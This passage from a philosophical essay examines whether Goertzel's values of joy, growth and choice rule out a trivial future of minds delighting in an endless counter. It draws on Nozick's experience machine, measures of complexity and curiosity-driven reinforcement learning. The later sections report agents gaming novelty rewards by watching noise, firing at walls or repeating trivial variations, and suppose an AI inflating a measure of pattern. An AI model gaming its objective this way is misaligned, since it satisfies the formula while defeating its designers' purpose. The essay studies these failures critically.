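An attitude must be about something, so it is harder to produce by brain stimulation than a sensation is. The blissful minds could take pleasure in their own bliss if they could still notice it, but a mind too overwhelmed by ecstasy to think would have the sensation without being pleased about anything. The enjoyed version avoids this difficulty because each mind is pleased that the next number has arrived.

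Feldman also discusses hedonist theories that give extra weight to some pleasures. One gives more weight to a pleasure if its object is real. That would reduce the value of life on an experience machine, where a user is pleased to have written a novel that she never wrote. It would not discount the pleasure of a mind that enjoys the register, since the number really did arrive. Another theory gives more weight to a pleasure if its object deserves to be enjoyed. This would discount delight in a count very heavily, but it relies on the kind of judgement that joy, growth and choice leave out.

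In *Joy and Pain*, Goertzel credits the psychologist Paulhan with the idea that happiness is the feeling of increasing order. He calls joy itself raw and unanalysable, and describes the pattern that accompanies it as increasing unity. The feeling and the pattern don't always occur together. He mentions people with neurological disorders who recognise a pain that doesn't hurt, and depressed people who are, in some sense, happy without enjoying it. He thinks the typical human experience of joy needs both the pattern and the emotion.

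The stimulated minds would be in the opposite condition, with all the emotion and little or none of the structure. One reader of the post concludes that stimulating the pleasure centre would not give "true joy", because it only confuses the body's mechanism for registering joy. The reader compares it to phantom limb pain, which is real but misleading about the state of the body. This comparison seems to me to support the counterexample, since a person with phantom limb pain is still in pain.

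Joy that doesn't accurately reflect the state of the mind should still be joy, just as pain that doesn't accurately reflect the state of the body is still pain.

The word "increasing" still counts against a mind held at its maximum, unless the feeling of an increase is enough. If it is, the machines could produce that feeling with something like a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever without getting any higher. In the enjoyed version, each number brings a small real increase, but the longing for the next one must then reopen the gap. This joy therefore comes in pulses, and the mind ends up no more unified than before.

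Goertzel's case against stasis relies on habituation. He observes that lottery winners are ecstatic for a while but no happier in the long run, and infers that a life with new unities offers more potential joy than "more of the same". This is sensible for humans but doesn't apply to minds that never get used to anything. To deny that their bliss counts as joy, he would have to adopt the stricter reading of his text, in which joy requires a real increase in unity, even if a mind without that increase feels just as good.

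Nozick also cared about whether happiness rises, but he treated this as separate from happiness itself. He thought most people would prefer a life of increasing happiness to one of decreasing happiness with the same total, and would even give up some of that total to have their happiness rise over time. The stimulated minds' happiness neither rises nor falls, because it is always at its maximum. On the stricter reading of Goertzel, this means they lack joy, but on Nozick's view their lives lack something other than joy.

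### A machine with novelty and choice

The experience machine offers its user much more than an electrode does. In the 1974 version, the user chooses her experiences in advance from a large library based on the lives of many other people. After two years, she spends ten minutes or ten hours outside the tank choosing her experiences for the next two. While inside, she doesn't know she is on a machine. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody has to stay out to look after them.

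Nozick designed the experience machine to test whether anything matters except how life feels from the inside. It also does surprisingly well on growth and choice. A user could spend two years as a novelist and the next two as an explorer, without ever repeating a life. A convincing simulated jungle contains a lot of pattern, and she could choose each new life to build on the last. Her options are real alternatives, unlike a thousand variations of bliss. She also leaves the tank regularly and could presumably decide not to go back.

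In these respects the experience machine is a stronger counterexample than the register. It meets most of the literal requirements of Goertzel's values, and many people still find it a bad way to live. But it is also a much less extreme future, and someone who would hate to watch a count forever might be quite tempted by the library. A critic of the three values therefore has to choose between the register, which is obviously a poor future but may not satisfy the values, and the experience machine, which satisfies them better but is less obviously poor.

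The 1989 version allows less choice. A user can program the rest of her life all at once, and Nozick adds that on the machine she would not make any choices, and certainly not free ones, though she would seem to herself to be choosing. By that standard, a user of the two-year version makes real choices only for a few hours every two years.

### Contact with reality

Nozick gave three reasons for staying out of the tank. First, people want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. Second, they want to be a certain kind of person, and he thinks someone who has floated in a tank for years isn't brave, kind or witty, just "an indeterminate blob". Third, the machine limits them to a man-made reality, with no actual contact with anything deeper than people can construct.

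Nozick then imagined other machines to supply what the experience machine lacks. A transformation machine would turn its user into the sort of person she wanted to be, and a result machine would produce any result in the world that she would have produced. He still found these machines disturbing because they live people's lives for them. He suggested that people want to live ("an active verb") in contact with reality.

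Choice captures part of this, because doing something usually begins with a decision, and a person who decides nothing isn't living her own life. But a user of the result machine could decide what should happen and get it while the machine did all the work. Choice in Goertzel's sense requires beings to determine their destiny, and it isn't clear that they must also carry out what they decide.

The 2004 essay's stricter account of growth requires minds to grow in knowledge. An experience machine gives its user many vivid but false beliefs about her own life, such as that she has climbed a mountain. She cannot know something false, so these beliefs are not growth in this sense. She could still learn mathematics in the machine, since a proof is just as valid there.

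Joy is the closest match, at least as Goertzel describes it in *Joy, Growth and Choice*. Minds that really come together with their environments and each other are in contact with reality. Nozick's 1989 discussion includes a good test of this, in which everyone floats in the same tank and the machine gives each person a matching part of one shared illusion. He finds this less objectionable than a private illusion, but still objectionable. Goertzel's joy would be half present, because the users really would meet each other, but in surroundings that did not exist.

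But even here Goertzel defines joy as a feeling, and Nozick points out that a machine could also provide a feeling of being connected to reality. Nozick holds that the connection itself matters, whether or not anyone desires it. None of Goertzel's three values explicitly requires it. The same post says that Cosmism advocates joy, growth and freedom, and lists seeking to understand the universe as a separate aim. That aim is much closer to what Nozick had in mind.

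The register shows that contact with reality would not be enough by itself. Nobody in the counterexample has to believe anything false, so the complaint about illusion, which has received the most attention, does not apply. In the noticed and enjoyed versions, the minds see a real number on a real machine, and if numbers are not human inventions, they are also in touch with something deeper than people can construct. Nozick's other reasons still apply fully, since these minds do nothing and have almost no character.

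### Who would plug in?

Nozick expected his readers to refuse the machine, and researchers have since tested this in surveys by asking people whether they want a life on it. Hardly anyone denies that the user would enjoy herself. The answers are therefore better evidence about the value of stimulated pleasure than about whether it is pleasure.

Most people refuse when researchers ask them something close to the original question. In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), Dan Weijers found that 84 per cent of his participants would not connect. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 77 per cent said they would not enter and 13 per cent said they would.

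The status quo objection is that people may refuse Nozick's machine because they tend to prefer the state they are already in, and plugging in would mean giving up the only life they know. They might refuse for that reason even if they cared only about experience. One way to test this is to reverse the question and ask people to imagine that they have been on the machine all along.

In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already connected to an experience machine, and asked whether they would stay connected or return to their real lives. When told that in real life they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent chose to stay. When told they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, 50 per cent stayed, and when told nothing about their real lives, 46 per cent did. If people cared only about contact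 with reality, nearly everyone should have left in every case.

A defender of Nozick has some good replies. The prison result proves little, because Nozick had said in 1989 that the question is not whether the machine beats an extremely dire alternative. The case with no information may even help him. A little over half the students would have left a life that felt fine for one they knew nothing about, which is strange if only experience matters. Attachment to an existing life also may not be a bias. People on the machine may love the friends they seem to have there, and wanting to keep what one loves is not obviously a mistake. But Goertzel set aside this kind of reason when he declined to add Nostalgia to his values.

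Weijers tried to remove the effect of the status quo by asking about a stranger for whom neither option was more familiar. Opinion then divided almost evenly. That is a large change from 84 per cent, although people may also be more willing to risk a stranger's contact with reality than their own. He concluded that the improved scenario gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter to well-being.

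The machinery seems to put some people off. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, in *Nozick's Experience Machine: An Empirical Study* (2018), found that 29 per cent of participants would use the machine, but 53 per cent would take a pill that gave similar experiences. When the pill instead improved how well they functioned in the real world, 89 per cent would take it. The higher acceptance of the first pill than of the machine suggests that tanks and electrodes account for part of the resistance. Comparing the two pills is more useful for understanding joy, because the method stays the same and many more people accept it when its purpose is to improve how they function in the real world.

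The machines in these surveys offer rich and lifelike experiences. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* describes something closer to the counterexample, a device that gives "maximal, beyond-orgasmic pleasure" for a very long life while its user travels through deep space, where nobody can interfere. It reports that most people asked turn the device down, but gives no figures. One commenter replies that what people say they would do is nearly worthless as evidence, and that the streets would be deserted if such a machine were easy to get. He may be right about the streets, but the rats in the hypothalamus experiments showed that an animal's inability to stay away from a current is poor evidence that the current is good for it, or even that it feels good.

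## Growth measured as an increase in pattern

The second premise of the counterexample is that counting endlessly is a kind of growth. In 2004 Goertzel defined growth as an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns, which sounds measurable. He had published a formula for pattern twelve years earlier, and computer scientists have proposed several other measures of complexity. Whether the counter grows depends heavily on which measure one uses.

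### How much information a counter holds

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of "01" repeated a trillion times is very long but very simple. Goertzel's book *Structure of Intelligence* (1993) gives a program for it, which simply prints "01" that many times, and puts the program's length at 31 characters. A string with no regularities has no program much shorter than itself, so its complexity is about equal to its length.

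The register in the counterexample holds one number, t, which goes up by one every second. Written in binary, t takes about log2 t bits, which is about 20 for numbers around a million and 40 for numbers around a trillion. A program can contain those bits and print them, so the complexity of t is at most about log2 t plus a small fixed amount for the print instruction and a few bits to mark where the number ends. In one standard scheme, the marking takes 11 bits at a million and 13 at a trillion.

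Most n-bit strings need a program nearly n bits long. There are 2^n such strings but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n−10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that saves more than ten bits. The counter passes through every number, so the complexity of the number it holds has no upper limit.

The increase is extremely slow, though. The register reaches a million after less than twelve days and a trillion after about 32,000 years, and it would reach 80-bit numbers after about 19 quadrillion years. The increase is also unsteady, because the complexity drops sharply at numbers that a short program can print and recovers soon afterwards. For example, 2^40 is slightly more than a trillion, but a program can print it by storing only the exponent, which takes six bits.

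These figures leave out the choice of programming language, which matters a lot for small objects. *Structure of Intelligence* describes a sequence that has a program of length 1,000,000 on one computer. A second computer can run the same program by simulating the first, which might add 200,000 to the length. That addition is negligible for a sequence of a trillion digits but far larger than the difference between 20 bits and 40. Goertzel (2020), in *Grounding Occam's Razor in a Formal Theory of Simplicity*, makes the same complaint about practical uses of the measure. The calculation therefore shows how the complexity of the count increases in the long run, but gives little information about its value on any actual machine.

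In the long run, the counter passes a simple test for growth. In *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence*, Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016) wanted to define systems that keep producing new and sometimes more complex things, as life seems to. Their first definition requires only that, however complex the system is now, it will be more complex at some later time. They point out that a trivial program that produces all strings in order meets this definition if the measure is Kolmogorov complexity. Such a program is a counter, since they treat strings and whole numbers as interchangeable. The counter would therefore satisfy a principle that requires only continual increase in this kind of complexity.

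### Why maximising information produces noise

Goertzel's principle is to maximise growth, and a counter does this very poorly if growth is measured by Kolmogorov complexity. A stream of random bits gains about one bit of complexity per step, so after a trillion steps its record has a complexity of about a trillion bits, compared with 40 bits for the counter's register. An AI that maximised Kolmogorov complexity would fill its memory with random bits, much as some agents trained with a reward for novelty are drawn to noise.

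The tosses would have to be genuinely random, since a short program can generate a string that looks random. *Structure of Intelligence* gives the example of pi, in whose first ten thousand binary digits virtually no one would see any structure.

A theorem by Hernández-Orozco and colleagues makes the measure look even worse. If a deterministic system can be simulated by a computer and never returns to an earlier state, its complexity at time t equals the complexity of the number t, give or take a constant. Given the system's rules and starting state, a program can compute the state at time t by running the system for t steps, and it can recover t from that state by counting the steps until the state appears.

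The system in the theorem could be a register or a whole civilisation of software minds writing symphonies. The civilisation has a much larger constant, because its rules and starting state take longer to describe, but apart from that constant it gains complexity no faster than the register. Typically, both gain about 20 bits between the millionth second and the trillionth. Anything that grows much faster by this measure must get the extra complexity from chance. This applies to the complete state. One book from the civilisation's library can be more complex than the whole library, because its description must also specify which book it is.

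A defender of the three values might count only what is new given what already exists. Conditional Kolmogorov complexity measures this as the length of the shortest program that outputs one thing when given another as input. Given 999,999, the program only has to add one, so each new number contributes the same few bits or nothing. This excludes the counter, but it also excludes the civilisation, whose next state follows from its rules and its present state. A mathematical proof follows from its axioms in the same way, yet mathematicians still learn something from it because finding it takes work, which Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure.

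### Goertzel's measure of pattern

Goertzel knew about the problem with noise before 2004. In *Measuring Static Complexity* (1992), he objects that the standard measure of complexity ranks structureless sequences above a human, a tree or the sequence of primes. In the 1993 book, he suggests that "lack of structure" would be a better name for what it measures.

His own measure puts a number on how much simpler a pattern is than the thing it represents. Suppose that a program y, given the input z, produces the sequence x. The intensity of this pattern in x is

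(|x| − [a|y| + b|z| + cC(y, z)]) / |x|

Here |x| is the length of x, C(y, z) is the number of steps the program takes, and a, b and c are weights. If the intensity is above zero, y and z together form a pattern in x. The greatest possible intensity is 1. When running time has no weight and the other weights equal 1, the intensity is the share of x's length that the pattern saves.

One of Goertzel's examples is the string 10001 written five times in a row, which has 25 digits. An instruction to replace each 1 with 10001 takes 11 symbols, and the input 11111 takes five. The total is 16 instead of 25, which gives an intensity of 0.36. Goertzel also counts the five replacements as five steps, which would reduce the intensity to 0.16 if given full weight.

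The numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 have 5,888,896 digits when written out, and a program of 100 characters can print them. If running time is not counted, the intensity is about 0.99998, so by this measure the counter's record is nearly all pattern. Noise scores almost exactly zero, because the best program for it has to contain the whole sequence.

Including running time in the measure would change the result only by making the measure useless. A Turing machine, the idealised computer in Goertzel's definition, writes at most one symbol per step. If each step is weighted the same as a symbol, the total for producing a sequence is always at least the length of the sequence itself, so no sequence contains any pattern. If steps are weighted lightly enough for other things to contain patterns, the list would probably contain one too, because counting is quick.

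However, high intensity is not the same as growth. The list from 1 to 1,000 already scores 0.97 with the same program, and no list can score more than 1, so nearly all the increase in intensity happens within the first hour. Growth in Goertzel's sense requires the total amount of pattern to increase, and that total can be calculated in more than one way.

One way to measure growth is to count different patterns. Goertzel (2002), in *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification*, calls the set of all patterns in a thing its structure. The list of numbers arguably contains a single pattern, the rule for counting, however long it gets. One could also count the last digit repeating every ten numbers and the second-last every hundred, but these patterns follow from the rule, and another appears only when the numbers get a digit longer. The complexity of the main pattern doesn't increase, because the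 counting program stays the same.

Another way to measure pattern is to add up the digits saved. The list then gains pattern with every number, but so does a record that contains only zeros. A machine could write one zero per second to log the constant ecstatic scream that Goertzel wanted to rule out, and the log would count as endless growth.

So the counter barely grows on the better reading of Goertzel's mathematics. His 2021 paper also defines growth as creating new pattern, and the counter creates hardly any after its first few minutes.

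The counterexample can survive this if coin tosses replace the counter. Suppose that a machine tosses a coin 1,000 times and writes out the full sequence of results ten times. The block has 10,000 digits, but a program that produces it needs only one copy of the sequence and perhaps 20 more characters, so the intensity is about 0.9. The next block uses new tosses, so it contains a pattern that nothing earlier implies. If the blocks get longer, the patterns also get more complex. Each block could begin with all the tosses from the one before, which would supply much of the continuity that Goertzel asked for in 2009. The amount and complexity of patterns would then increase forever, as the 2004 definition requires, but the output would be of little interest.

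Goertzel's 2020 paper offers a possible reply. It measures pattern by how much simpler a thing becomes, relative to some context, when one adds operations to a basic set. For an image, the basic operations might place pixels beside, above and below each other, and the added ones might include arithmetic and copying. A compressed version of the image is a pattern if it is shorter than any description the basic operations allow. But the repeated coin tosses contain no such pattern if copying is already a basic operation, and neither does the list of numbers if adding 1 is.

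This excludes both machines, but it makes the amount of pattern depend on which operations one calls basic. Goertzel regards it as a strength of the theory that pattern depends on perspective. It is a problem if pattern is to be maximised, because an AI that could choose the basic operations could increase the pattern in the universe without changing anything else in it.

The 2002 document also defines emergence as the pattern in two things together beyond the pattern in each alone. Emergence distinguishes the versions of the counterexample better than total pattern does. In the separate version, the register and the minds are unrelated, so there is no emergence between them. In the enjoyed version, each mind's delight follows the numbers, so there is some emergence, but it consists of the same simple relation every second.

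### Measures that reject both counting and noise

Several other measures give low scores to both very regular things and random ones. One is Charles Bennett's logical depth, the running time of the fastest program that produces an object and is nearly as short as possible. A random string is shallow because its program contains the string and only has to print it. A long run of zeros is also shallow. A deep object has a short program that takes a long time to produce it.

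Moshe Koppel defines an object's sophistication by dividing its shortest description into a program, which captures the object's structure, and data, which capture the rest. The sophistication is the length of the program. For a random string, the program only prints the data, so the sophistication is very low. A small difference in total length can change the result a lot. *Structure of Intelligence* gives the example of a sequence with two descriptions, one with a program of length 50 and data of length 300, the other with a program of length 250 and data of length 110. The first is shorter by ten, so Koppel's procedure chooses it and the sophistication is 50, whereas the second would make it 250.

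The remaining two measures depend on the observer. Schmidhuber's compression progress is the number of bits an observer saves by finding a better way to compress what it has already seen. Edward Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended for an observer if its products are novel and learnable. Roughly, products are novel if those further in the future are harder to predict from what the observer knows now. They are learnable if seeing more of the earlier ones makes the later ones easier to predict.

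The table applies each measure to the written record of five processes. It gives depth relative to the length of the record, since any long record takes a long time to write. The entries for mathematics are partly guesses, because nobody can calculate most of these quantities for a real body of knowledge.

| Measure | Counter | Noise | Digits of pi | Growing list of primes | Developing mathematics |
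|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity | Rises very slowly | Rises by one bit a step | Rises very slowly | Rises very slowly | Rises very slowly if a fixed program produces it |
| Pattern intensity | Near 1 | Near 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 | Probably high |
| Logical depth | Low | Low | Fairly low, since fast methods exist | Fairly low, for the same reason | Probably high |
| Sophistication | Low | Low | Low | Low | Unclear, and limited if a fixed program produces it |
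| Compression progress | Stops once the observer can count | None | One jump, if the observer finds the rule | A few jumps, then none | Continues while the observer keeps learning |
| Novel and learnable | Not novel for long | Not learnable | Not learnable without the rule, not novel with it | For a while | Yes, if the observer can keep up |

The last four measures all exclude the counter. Three of them still accept something pointless.

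Logical depth measures how much computation went into producing something, whether or not that computation was useful. A machine could satisfy this measure by taking a number, scrambling it a billion times by a fixed rule with no known shortcut, and writing down the result. It could then scramble the next number two billion times. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues discuss a procedure, described by Bennett, that produces strings of a chosen depth.

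The repeated coin tosses do well on both measures that involve an observer. The observer can't predict a block the first time it appears, but can predict the second copy. If the blocks keep getting longer, there is always more to learn and the observer always learns it, as if memorising an endless series of invented telephone directories. The observer does acquire information, so the objection that it learns nothing, which works well against the counter, no longer applies. A critic would have to object instead that the directories are not worth learning, which neither measure takes into account.

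Compression progress has another weakness if one adds up an observer's gains and ignores its losses. The machines could erase each mind's knowledge of arithmetic every night, so that the mind discovered counting again every morning. The original register would then be enough to keep producing gains.

### A limit on growth by fixed rules

Sophistication is harder to satisfy with a trick. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues explain why while showing that it is hard to satisfy by any method. They reject their first definition as too easy and define strong open-ended evolution, which also requires that complexity not fall significantly as the system develops. They allow drops that grow more slowly than the complexity itself. The plain counter fails this requirement even when measured by Kolmogorov complexity, because its complexity collapses at powers of two. A growing record of coin tosses would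 pass, so they also switch to measures that give random objects a low score.

They use three such measures: sophistication, a variant called coarse sophistication, and a version of logical depth that grades running times on an enormously stretched scale. Suppose that a fixed program generates an endless sequence of different states. The program and the number t together describe the state at step t. Most values of t have no short description, so t counts as the random part and the program is the only structure left. At infinitely many steps, therefore, the sophistication of the state can exceed the complexity of the program by at most a term of order log log t, which is about five at a trillion steps.

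The main theorem applies this to systems that adapt to an environment. A system counts as adapted when a short program can work out the environment from the system's state. In the paper's simplest example, the environment is the position of food on a grid, and an organism is adapted if a short set of rules, applied to its genetic code, gives that position. The environment can change, so the system may have to adapt repeatedly. If its adapted states show strong open-ended evolution by these measures, then no algorithm can compute when they will occur, and any algorithm that tries can identify only a finite number of them. Highly complex states may still occur, but nobody has a general method for finding them.

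This is a problem for a defender who defines growth as a steady increase in sophistication. The definition would exclude the register, the scrambled numbers and the coin-tossing machine, but also a civilisation of software minds that ran forever on fixed, computable rules, even if it constantly made new mathematics. Goertzel's hopes for the future depend largely on software minds. Such a civilisation might still develop for a very long time before the theorem's limit mattered, but the three values are supposed to provide endless growth.

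The paper conjectures that a similar limit holds for every adequate measure of complexity. It does not prove this for Bennett's original version of logical depth, and it acknowledges that his procedure for producing deep strings may be a counterexample. If it is, his measure escapes the limit but can be satisfied by pointless scrambling.

Their paper does describe one system with strong open-ended evolution, as measured by the stretched version of depth. It adapts a model of evolution by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. Each organism is a program, and its successor is a slightly mutated program that runs for longer before it stops. No computer could run this system exactly, because it would have to determine in advance which programs ever stop, and no algorithm can do that for all programs. The paper acknowledges that the system might seem unnatural, but compares it to the biosphere, where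 an organism's dying out shows that it can't survive.

The only task of Chaitin's organisms is to name the largest number they can. A system that passes the strictest of these tests is therefore, in a sense, still counting upwards, although it skips almost all the numbers.

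## What learning systems do when novelty is rewarded

Researchers have built many systems that pursue novelty, and some of them settled for something trivial. This suggests that systems can satisfy a measure of growth in trivial ways in practice, not only in theory.

### Goertzel's reward for new pattern

Goertzel planned to reward Novamente's concept-forming processes for new patterns and good feelings. He suggested a similar reward for logical inference, favouring relationships that were new and surprising or likely to accompany the system's happiness. He thought the design already contained choice, because its many software agents made their own decisions within limits.

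Goertzel wanted to build joy, growth and choice into the whole system instead of placing them at the top, so that following any other principle would seem "profoundly unnatural" to it. He thought this could work only for abstract principles. A designer could reward a process for making something new, but couldn't build "Be nice to humans" into the logic of concept formation.

The proposal was a design idea, and the essay reports no experiment with it. If the system measured new patterns crudely, a process could earn a reward for forming the concept of a set with a million members, then another for a set with a million and one. If larger sets also pleased the system, the process could collect both the novelty reward and the pleasure forever, much like a mind in the enjoyed version of the counterexample.

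The developers might notice the problem and correct it. Goertzel wanted them to bring up the young AI by example and scolding, and to spend much of their time studying and modifying its internals.

### How a curiosity bonus works

Reinforcement learning gives a program, called the agent, numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour so that it earns more of them. This works badly when rewards are rare. An agent rewarded only for reaching the end of a maze may never get there by accident, and then it has nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore often add a bonus for encountering something new.

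Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used the error in a prediction as the bonus. Each step works like this:

1. The agent receives an image x_t and takes an action a_t.
2. A neural network f predicts the features of the next image, a shorter description written φ(x_{t+1}).
3. The next image arrives, and the agent gets the squared error of the prediction, ‖f(x_t, a_t) − φ(x_{t+1})‖², as its reward.
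4. The network trains on what happened, so it will make a smaller error next time.

A corridor the agent has walked many times soon yields almost no reward, so the agent does better by going somewhere else.

Rewarding novelty worked surprisingly well in 54 simulated environments, most of them video games, even though the agents never received the game's score. One version scored higher than random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games. Another agent got through 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. The agents tended to avoid dying, because death sent them back to an opening scene that the network could already predict. Burda and colleagues suggest that novelty and progress go together in these games because designers use new things to guide players through the game.

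A bonus for prediction error fails when the next image is random. Suppose a screen shows 0 or 1 with equal probability. The best prediction is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 every time, so an agent rewarded for squared error receives 0.25 per step however long the network trains. A familiar corridor gives almost no bonus. An agent that maximises the bonus should therefore stay at the screen, which researchers call the noisy TV problem.

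The register in the counterexample would normally stop producing reward once the network learned to add one, because the prediction error would disappear. But Burda and colleagues point out that a poor learning algorithm or an inadequate model can cause the same problem as real randomness. A network that never learned to carry digits would keep mispredicting the count, and its agent would keep earning reward for watching.

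### The noisy TV experiments

Burda and colleagues saw no such effect in their games, so they built an environment to produce it. The agent started in one room of a nine-room maze, with the goal in the farthest room. Agents rewarded only at the goal never found it, while agents with the curiosity bonus usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a TV in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, though with enough training some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently.

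Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, describe that agent as switching channels forever, which overstates the result. Their own experiments produced a more striking example without a deliberately added distraction. They used a standard set of actions for simulated 3D mazes, which includes firing a weapon. Agents given a bonus for prediction error learned to fire until they ran out of ammunition, because each shot produced an image that the network predicted badly.

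In a maze with no goal, the curious agents scored 72 for the ground they covered, while agents with no bonus, which had nothing to learn from, scored 191. Taking away the weapon barely helped, as the curious agents then scored 87 against 217. They seemed to get stuck near walls with varied textures, where a small movement changes the view most.

Savinov and colleagues got a score of 475 by counting a place as novel only if it is several steps away from anything their agent remembers from the episode. A new channel is one step away from the old one, so it earns no bonus.

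They also tested their method with random noise in a quarter of the agent's view. The reward from reaching goals fell from 23.8 to 7.7 with the prediction-error bonus and from 41.6 to 28.2 with the better version of their own bonus. But it also fell from 27.0 to 11.6 for agents with no novelty bonus, so much of the drop probably came from the noise making the maze harder to learn.

### What later methods fixed

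Another solution is to have the network predict something that is never random. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, trained a network to predict a second network's output for the current image. The second network's settings were chosen at random and then fixed, so its output is arbitrary but always the same for the same image. The prediction error is therefore high for unfamiliar images and falls as the agent sees more like them, and a coin toss adds no permanent error.

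"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" tested a bonus for failing to predict the output of a fixed, random network on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards. Agents with this bonus averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for agents with no bonus and 400 for agents with a bonus for failing to predict the next image. The agent with the next-image bonus went back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the player's last action at random, so the network could not reliably predict whether a step near the boundary would take the agent across. The doorway therefore kept producing the bonus, as a TV showing random images would.

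Once the better agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often spent its time jumping back and forth over a moving skull or getting on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous moments stay rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to achieve. This behavior is closer to the counterexample than watching static is, since the agent repeats one small, risky act that still counts as slightly new.

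According to *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023), the bonus can also disappear over time as the predicting network adapts, which leaves the agent with no reason to explore.

The oldest proposed remedy is to reward the agent only when its prediction errors shrink, an idea that *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces to Schmidhuber's work in 1991. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), Hou, An and Du developed a practical version. It estimates the network's error before its latest update, subtracts its current error, and rewards the agent with the difference. With a random screen the two errors are about equal, so the agent should earn nothing.

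They compared this bonus with several others in MountainCar, a simulation of a car in a valley. In the noisy version, one action freezes the car and fills the agent's observations with random numbers. The table gives the share of possible states that agents visited, averaged over five runs.

| What the bonus rewards | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in predicting features the agent can affect | 90.9% | 12.8% |
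| Errors in predicting a fixed random network | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Disagreement among several networks | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |

Predicting only what the agent can affect should remove the distraction of a TV that changes by itself, but it doesn't help when the agent holds the remote control. Of the seven methods compared, learning progress lost the least to noise, although four of the others explored more when there was no noise. In a 3D maze, learning progress did best in both noisy versions and slightly worse than another method in the version without noise. So the noisy TV is much less of a problem than it was in 2018, but Hou and colleagues still call robust exploration an open problem.

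### Endless small variations

A reward for learning progress gives an agent nothing for random noise or, once it can count, for the register, but it can still reward an endless supply of small things to learn. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) imagine an agent that keeps rearranging silverware into slightly new configurations. Each one is learnable and so earns some reward, and the agent never does anything else.

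A similar problem affects novelty search, which rewards behaviour for differing from an archive of earlier behaviour. The method often finds more interesting solutions than a search for one goal, as Burda and colleagues note in their large-scale study. But there are usually far more small variations on a task than really different tasks. If each variation counts as new, the archive can fill up with them.

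OMNI uses a language model to predict which tasks people would find interesting. The model has learned from a vast amount of human writing, including writing about what fascinates or bores people. Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They chose 15 interesting tasks and added 90 boring ones that repeated them in different amounts, such as collecting two to ten pieces of wood. They also added 1,023 tasks that the agent could never complete.

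When the program picked tasks at random, the agent learned three of the 15 interesting tasks. It learned nine when the program favoured tasks with high learning progress. In the full method, GPT-3 also judged which tasks were boring, and the program made those a thousand times less likely to come up. The agent then learned 14. It also learned more tasks overall, 82 compared with 55 for learning progress alone, so it must have picked up many of the repeats with almost no extra training while learning the interesting tasks.

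These boring tasks closely resemble the count, and the language model handled them well. It also handled combinations of two tasks and tasks that differed only in wording, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood", which are effectively nominal options. However, the researchers had decided in advance what was boring, and their instructions to the model included examples of interesting choices. Almost everyone would agree that collecting eight pieces of wood adds little to collecting seven. The experiment doesn't test cases where people disagree.

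Zhang and colleagues also tried OMNI in a simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks. GPT-4 proposed new ones, such as slicing a potato, and wrote code to check whether the agent had done them. The agent learned 13 tasks, compared with two for learning progress alone. This result is weaker evidence about triviality because the tasks in the comparison were random and mostly too difficult.

A successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), adds a check after the model has proposed a task. A language model compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and classifies it as interestingly different or not. This should catch most tasks that differ only in a number, since collecting nine pieces of wood would be compared with collecting eight.

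*A Matter of Interest* (2025) compared language models' judgements of how interesting various maths problems are with those of 63 people recruited online, and also surveyed 48 participants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Some models agreed with the online group more than others. The researchers used "What is 28 + 13?" as a check and excluded anyone who rated it above 90 for interest. A mind in the enjoyed version of the counterexample would presumably rate the sum that highly and be excluded.

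*What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) objects that exploring agents have relied on a language model to judge what is interesting, without comparing its judgements with what people select. The paper makes that comparison for mathematicians and finds that a language model and computable features of theorems complement each other. This suggests that the model's judgement is useful but misses something that a formula can capture.

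### Formulas and values in words

The experiments give critics of the three values some support, but less than they may seem to. Agents found easy ways to satisfy particular reward formulas. A reward for prediction error can be earned from noise, and a reward for learning progress can be earned from endless variation. Another formula might reward neither, and repeated failures to find one would not prove that it can't exist. The agents were also very simple. The one that fired at the walls had no representation of what its bonus was for, so it could not have realised that it was failing to serve that purpose.

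A superintelligence that received Goertzel's values in words might interpret them more sensibly. OMNI's language model, given a request for "interestingly different skills", largely ignored the repeats. A current model would probably also classify the register as a poor example of growth, although it would base that judgement on human writing, which may not suit minds very different from ours.

However, a model that recognises bad examples may still be fooled when another system searches for ones it misses. Zhang and colleagues expect any model of what is interesting to show faults under such optimisation, and they recommend correcting it regularly with human feedback. OMNI used its model to choose among tasks, not as a target for a powerful optimiser.

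Goertzel's plan for Novamente used both words and formulas. Lessons in ethics might teach the system what growth was for, but the processes rewarded for new patterns would resemble the curiosity agents much more than a reader of his essay.

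## What makes a new thing trivial

Every number in the register is new, yet hardly anyone would call the next one interesting. Neither formal measures of complexity nor rewards for novelty fully explain why. Philosophers have tried to explain directly what a pointless activity lacks, and some of their examples closely resemble the register.

### Grass, stones and table legs

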